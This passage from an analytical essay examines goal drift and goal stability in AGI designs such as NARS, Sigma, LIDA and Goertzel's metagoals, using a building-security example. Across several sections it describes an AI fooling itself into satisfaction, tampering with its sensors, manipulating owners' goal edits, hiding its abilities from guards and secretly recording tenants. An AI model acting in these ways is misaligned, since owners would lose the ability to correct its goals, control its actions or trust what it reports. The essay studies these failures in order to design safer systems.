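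The built-in feelings can correct the attraction. When looking at the monitors stops bringing relief, the ordinary learning rule lowers their value, and McCall's LIDA agent has revised a learned attraction in this way. However, the correction works only for outcomes that affect the agent's feelings. If burglars replace the live pictures with recordings of empty corridors, the agent still feels relief and the monitors become more attractive, even though the building is less safe.

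The argument about derived goals applies least to the 2015 version of Sigma, where intermediate steps do not become goals. Sigma could still acquire something like a habit, though the goal that the modeller set would not change. If checking the cameras has often led to good results, reinforcement learning gives the operator for checking them a high value, which may take time to fall after the cameras stop helping.

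Sigma is more exposed to representation drift, because its measure of progress depends on what the network has learned. Suppose the goal is "safe" with a probability of 1, and the network has learned to treat quiet corridors as a sign of safety. If the cameras show no movement, the network might assign "safe" a probability of 0.99, which gives a progress score of √0.99, or about 0.995. The score would be the same even if the burglars were in a stairwell with no camera.

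## Proposals for keeping a learning system's goals within bounds

If Wang is right that original goals cannot determine later ones, designers need other ways to limit how a system's goals change. They can control what the system experiences, give it goals about its own goals, or slow changes in its motivation.

### Teaching the system

In NARS, every derived goal comes from a parent goal and a belief. Since beliefs come from experience, Wang concludes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that controlling a system means controlling its experience as well as its original goals. For example, teaching a security system about fires gives it evidence against locking the fire exits.

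In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) compare a new general-purpose system to a baby, because it will have little knowledge and only the resources its developers give it. At this stage, people can confine it, run it in a virtual world, monitor it and reset it. Explosive growth would require more hardware, better software, or new knowledge and skills, so they propose that people watch for these and let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with. They also propose that teachers show it peaceful ways to achieve its goals and explain the risks of aggression. Bieger and colleagues think a system is unlikely to consider using skills in which it has no training.

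*Raising AI* (2014) explains why a tutor can speed up learning. A beginner at a hard task may fail whatever it does, so all its actions seem equally bad. A security system might not catch a burglar in its first year, but a tutor could reward it for noticing an unlocked door.

Bas Steunebrink applies a similar approach to changes that a system makes to itself. As the Future of Life Institute describes his proposal, the system makes very small, reversible changes, tests them against experience, and slowly phases in those that work. This limits the damage from any one change, but some harm appears too late for the test to catch, such as the harm from locking fire exits, which may not appear until there is a fire.

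The plan in *Safe Baby AGI* depends on people noticing when the system is becoming dangerous. Critics of confinement worry that an advanced AI could charm its guards or hide its abilities. Bieger and colleagues reply that an early system could not do this, and that no one expects a system to go from harmless to catastrophic in a single step. But people still have to judge when the early stage has ended, partly from behaviour that a more capable system could fake.

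Teaching can also wear off. Suppose a NARS teacher enters the same lesson ten times with the default value (1.0, 0.9), which gives it 90 units of favourable evidence. Once the system starts work, it has one experience a day that seems to contradict the lesson, each adding one unit of negative evidence. After 60 days the expectation has fallen to just under 0.60, and after 90 days it is 0.5, as if the system had never had the lesson. A system that stopped learning after its education would avoid this but would no longer be adaptive.

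### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving a system *metagoals*, which are goals about how its other goals may change. He doubts that designers can simply make part of the program unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and the system might persuade or bribe someone to change them.

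His metagoal for stability requires each change in the system's goals to be smaller than the last. If G(t) stands for the goals at time t, N for a fixed interval, and d for a measure of the distance between two sets of goals, the condition is

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N)), where c < 1

Suppose safety and surveillance are a distance of 1 apart, a security system's goals change by 0.2 in the first week, and each later change must be less than c times the one before. If c is 0.8, the next two changes must be below 0.16 and 0.128, and all the changes total less than 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The system's goals could therefore move almost all the way from safety to surveillance. If c is 0.5, the total stays below 0.4.

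Goertzel expects random events to keep disturbing the goals, so the changes would settle at a small size instead of disappearing. This weakens the limit considerably. If the goals change by 0.01 every week in the same direction, they will have moved by 1 after 100 weeks. The metagoal would not reverse this drift, because it compares the current goals with recent ones and not with the originals.

Goertzel therefore also considers the whole system, including its goals, memory and ways of thinking. He represents it as a probability distribution over possible states, and uses F for the process that changes this distribution over a longer period. He argues that F brings any two starting points x and y closer together on average:

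E[d(F(x), F(y))] ≤ c · d(x, y), where c < 1

By the contraction mapping theorem, a process that always does this reaches the same stable result from any starting point. Goertzel describes his argument as semi-formal and does not claim to have proved that the metagoal has this effect.

Satisfying the metagoal does not ensure that F meets the condition. Two systems could start a distance of 1 apart and make the same ever smaller changes in the same direction. Both would satisfy the metagoal but stay just as far apart. If F did meet the condition, a system that started with the goal of safety and one that started with the goal of surveillance would end up with the same goals. A designer who wants to preserve safety needs a process that returns to that particular goal.

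Goertzel lists seven ways in which his argument could fail. The examples apply them to the security system.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The system puts too little effort into the metagoal | It spends nearly all its time on cameras and burglars |
| Outside events change its goals faster than the metagoal can steady them | New tenants make new requests every day |
| A rare event causes a very large change | After one fire, the system gives up every goal except fire prevention |
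| The distance measure misses something important | It compares the wording of goals while "safe" comes to mean "empty" |
| A small change has a sudden, large effect | The desire for surveillance crosses a threshold and the system starts following everyone |
| The system has several stable states | It switches back and forth between privacy and surveillance |
| The metagoal loses influence | The system acts increasingly on habits that the metagoal does not cover |

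The last problem resembles Goertzel's own objection to unchangeable parts, since in both cases the system learns to work around a restriction. He accepts that metagoals cannot guarantee desirable development, but wants them to make it more likely.

He also proposes metagoals for *moderated goal evolution*, which let goals keep changing at a limited pace. One sets a maximum change k per interval:

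d(G(t + N), G(t)) ≤ k

It also requires the system to keep its likely future states within a limited range, ensure that mixtures of workable states are also workable, and avoid small changes that have large effects. These conditions correspond to the assumptions under which Schauder's theorem guarantees that a process leaves at least one state unchanged. Goertzel argues that the system could approach such a state by searching through possible changes to itself. Its goals could still change, but the pattern of change would be stable.

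The limit k restricts how fast the goals can change, but not how far they can move over time. A limit of 0.02 a week allows a total change of 1.04 in a year. Another version sets a target for how much the goals vary and has the system try to get closer to it. A system whose goals varied less than the target would then have a reason to make them vary more.

The search would probably also take a lot of computation, because the system may have to simulate many versions of itself. Goertzel thinks it suits systems with abundant resources, whereas Wang's argument is about systems that are short of them.

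### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), Goertzel shifts the question from how a system alters its goals to what happens when it loses one. Goertzel calls a goal *stored* if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system, *stable* if the system's deliberate changes to itself do not drift away from it, and *possessed* if the rest of the system would regenerate it after the sentence was deleted. For example, if an honest person somehow lost the value of honesty, their memories, habits and relationships would probably restore it.

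By this test, NARS protects the wrong goals. If someone deletes the desire for surveillance, the system can derive it again from the goal of safety and its belief about cameras, but it cannot recover a deleted goal of safety unless other goals support it.

Goertzel's design stores each core value together with the memories and links from which the system could rebuild it. Repair rules restore missing parts, and a running score tracks the remaining damage. Before the system makes a deliberate change, a checkpoint tests whether repair can keep up. Suppose each round of changes and accidental damage adds 0.10 to the score. If repair then removes half of the total, the score never rises above 0.20. If repair removes only 0.08, the score rises by just 0.02 per round but still reaches 1 after about 50 rounds.

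The repair rules keep forgetting and tampering from gradually wearing the value away. The checkpoint is also necessary because, without it, one large approved change could destroy both the value and the memories needed to rebuild it. Repair has to compete for processing time, so an attacker could remove a value without changing it directly, by depriving the repair process of that time. Goertzel would therefore guarantee the repair process a minimum share of resources. When he described the design, he had worked out the mathematics but had not yet run the experiments.

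One reader of the post pointed out that the score measures how far the system has moved from its current value, not whether the move was a mistake. If the owner teaches the security system that safety must include privacy, the repair rules could restore the old meaning as if the lesson were damage. Getting the initial values right therefore matters more when a system is better at preserving them.

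People could correct mistakes by editing the system's goals, but the system might then try to influence the editing. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) proposes a safety layer that lets people repeatedly improve an agent's utility function and suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate this process. People could still make bad edits. Goertzel's design would need a similar way to accept corrections, so that its repair rules restored the owner's latest version of the goals.

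### MetaMo

MetaMo, which Goertzel and Lian presented in 2025, applies some of the same mathematics to motivation as a whole. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe the framework and adapt it for agents that talk with people. Its motivational state combines goals with *modulators*, which are processing settings like those in MicroPsi. In each cycle, the system appraises the situation and then makes a decision, and F stands for the two steps together. The stability condition is

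d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, where c < 1

The extra term ε allows for small disturbances. With c = 0.9 and ε = 0.02, two motivational states that start far apart will eventually be no more than about 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 apart. A small difference in mood therefore can't grow into completely different priorities.

Two *overgoals* influence how fast the state changes. Individuation favours continuity and safety limits, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. In Mikeda and Goertzel's version, the system moves only part of the way towards each proposed new state. The fraction is

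α = α₀(1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

Suppose α₀ is 0.2, β₀ is 0.1, and a security system's weight on safety is 0.90. Some process repeatedly proposes lowering that weight to 0.50.

| Individuation | Transcendence | α | Weight after 1 update | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The cautious setting gives the owner more time to notice the change, but the weight ends up at almost the same value. The method slows a bad proposal but has no test for whether it is bad.

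Mikeda and Goertzel also want strong objections to have nearly the force of a veto. Their formula gives each possible action a score for each goal, reduces that score if there are objections, and adds up the results. However, an objection reduces only the score for the goal it belongs to. Suppose the security system considers secretly recording conversations. Competence has a weight of 0.5 and reducing uncertainty a weight of 0.3, and recording scores 0.9 on both. Legitimacy, which covers rules and ethics, has a weight of 0.2, and a total objection reduces its score to 0:

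recording: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72

asking tenants: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65

The system records the conversations. To create a real veto, the designer would have to attach the objection to every goal or reject the action before scoring it.

The agent also tries to keep needs such as competence and affiliation within acceptable ranges, so it does not have to pursue any of them without limit. This offers some protection against excesses such as Mikeda and Goertzel's example of a "pathological caretaker" that tries to maximise nurturing forever.

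The project notice *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)* links to code for the framework, but Mikeda and Goertzel present their own architecture as a partly formal design, not a complete working system. They have not yet shown that its scoring rule satisfies the stability condition, and they acknowledge that its account of values and legitimacy needs more work.

### Feeling satisfied without improving anything

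Every system that measures its own success has a possible shortcut. In NARS, satisfaction depends on the gap between the system's desires and its beliefs. Suppose the security system's desire for a safe building has an expectation of 0.95, and its belief that the building is safe has an expectation of 0.30.

| What happens | Desire | Belief | Satisfaction | Is the building safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
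| Nothing yet | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.35 | No |
| The system gets a broken lock repaired | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes |
| It looks only at quiet corridors | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | No |
| It comes to care less about safety | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.95 | No |
| It overwrites the satisfaction value | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.00 | No |

NARS tends to favour concepts associated with positive feeling, and this pleasure-seeking can push it towards the third row even if it has no plan to deceive itself. If satisfaction is 0.9 for the locks and 0.2 for the fire doors, equal attention gives an average of 0.55. Giving the locks four times as much attention raises the average to 0.76, although the fire doors are no better. NARS also lowers the priority of goals that are already satisfied, which works against this bias. Whether that is enough depends on the strength of the pleasure-seeking parameter.

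The danger is greater if satisfaction itself becomes a goal. Suppose a user enters the feeling statement "I am satisfied" as a goal with the default value, and the system believes with the value (0.9, 0.9) that watching a quiet corridor makes it satisfied. The system then derives a desire to watch the corridor with an expectation of 0.79, which is enough to act on if the threshold is 0.6. A designer could let NARS report its satisfaction but prevent it from adopting satisfaction as a goal.

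The feeling operator only reads the satisfaction value, so to overwrite it the system would need another operation that could change it, or the ability to edit its own program. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* notes that a system with a model of itself can predict the effects of changing its goals or body and plan such changes. NARS has a concept of itself and learns what its operations do. If a designer gave it an operation for editing satisfaction, it could learn the effects of that operation the same way it learns about braking.

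LIDA agents could also learn to tamper with their own sensors, because they learn to like whatever brings good feelings. If a delivery robot knocks its battery sensor loose and the discomfort of low charge disappears, it may learn to like loosening the sensor, since this brings relief faster than an hour at a charging station. The false feeling could also affect what the robot attends to and does. Separate sensors for voltage and distance travelled would make this mistake less likely, because the robot would have to disable both.

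Sigma's desirability score cannot change the goal, but it depends on beliefs. Ordinary probability provides some protection against the system making itself more confident by choosing where to look. Suppose the system gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 and expects a corridor to be quiet with probability 0.8. Quiet would raise the probability of "safe" to 0.95, and movement would lower it to 0.2. The average after looking is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, the same as before, so the system cannot expect to gain confidence by looking. But if its network does not account for where the camera is pointing, the system can turn the camera to a wall, see no movement and raise the probability to 0.95.

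The formula for progress can also discourage the system from finding out the truth. With a definite goal, progress is the square root of the probability, so it is √0.8 ≈ 0.89 if the system doesn't look. If the designer has Sigma calculate progress for each possible observation and then average the results, looking gives 0.8 × √0.95 + 0.2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.87, so the system would slightly prefer not to look. Calculating progress from the average probability avoids this preference, and a reward for curiosity could outweigh it.

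### What people can inspect and adjust

An owner who suspects any of these problems can learn more from an explicit list of goals than from behaviour alone. In NARS, the owner can read each goal with its desire-value, its priority and part of the record of its origin, then correct a belief or enter an opposing goal. In Sigma, the owner can edit the desired distribution directly. In LIDA, the owner can check which feelings are active and what the agent has learned to like, but must infer the agent's aims from several parts of the system.

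La VIDA, the agent that chooses new goals when its old ones no longer make sense, stores its goals in a particularly readable form. Addison gives each goal a utility from 0 to 20, an urgency from 0 to 5, and scores for ten human values, such as security and benevolence. Each goal under consideration also has a status showing its progress from formulation to execution. If the agent chose scrap metal over shopping, its owner could see whether high utility or rising urgency was the reason. However, the designer entered most of these numbers by hand, so they may still be wrong.

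Appraisal values help find faults too. If a security system ignores a fire alarm, a low surprise score suggests it has learned to expect alarms, while a high surprise score with no goal attached suggests it has not learned why alarms matter. Mikeda and Goertzel's agent would also record the type of action it selected, such as "clarify" or "stay silent", before producing any words. They admit that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, and they want people to be able to audit both its motivational state and its actions.

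A goal is harder to read when its terms have changed meaning. In NARS, a term's meaning consists of its relations to other terms in the system's experience. Wang and colleagues note that the system can use terms, such as "drib", that mean nothing to people. To check whether "safe" has drifted towards "empty", the owner has to read the relations as well as the goal. If every term has 50 relations, the owner has 50 to read for "safe", up to 2,500 for the terms related to it, and up to 125,000 for the terms related to those.

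A system's goals may also change suddenly. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel describes how a concept in a growing mind can change gradually for a while and then take a very different form. He thinks people can often identify a system's goals in hindsight, but generally cannot predict what they will be after a fundamental change. His OpenCog architecture can store its reward function as ordinary knowledge that the system can refine. This makes the function easier to read, but the system may have changed it since its owner last read it.

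A practical check is to ask the system about specific situations instead of the meanings of words. The owner could list 100 situations, including an empty building with locked exits, and ask the system every month which are safe. NARS can answer with truth-values, so the owner could see when its answer for the locked building began to change. The check would miss changes in situations not on the list.

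### Agents built on language models

Mikeda and Goertzel observe that most conversational agents built on language models have no explicit motivational system, only motivation implicit in their prompts and training. An owner can read and replace a goal in a prompt, but the tendencies that come from training are spread across the model's parameters, with no separate entry for each goal. A system with Goertzel's metagoals would therefore have nothing obvious to measure. Developers could instead compare how different versions of the model behave in the same test situations, with the same risk of missing whatever the tests leave out.

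Control through experience partly applies to language models. Developers choose the training material and the behaviour they reward, and they can restrict an agent's access to money, tools and the internet. But a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about deception and warfare before anyone starts teaching it how to behave, so it has no equivalent of the ignorant childhood that Bieger and colleagues rely on. False satisfaction also occurs in training. If a grader rewards answers that look correct, the model can learn to produce convincing answers instead of correct ones.

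Research on how these models change their own instructions is still limited. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) distinguishes a system that revises its own standard of evaluation from one whose designers change it, and generally places training on human feedback in the second group. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's behaviour. The researchers found no words related to domination, deception or power-seeking in 134 prompts that the models had written with complete freedom. This is mildly reassuring, but a prompt can express a harmful goal without those words, and a model with a harmless prompt can still behave harmfully. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) is better suited to studying that second problem because it examines both what models report about their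 motivation and how they behave.

Designers can also add an explicit motivational system around a language model. In Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture, the model helps suggest actions, and a separate process with readable needs and goals chooses between them. The owner can inspect the choice, but the model's training still affects which options are available. If neither the model nor any other part of the system suggests asking the tenants before recording them, the motivational system cannot choose to ask.
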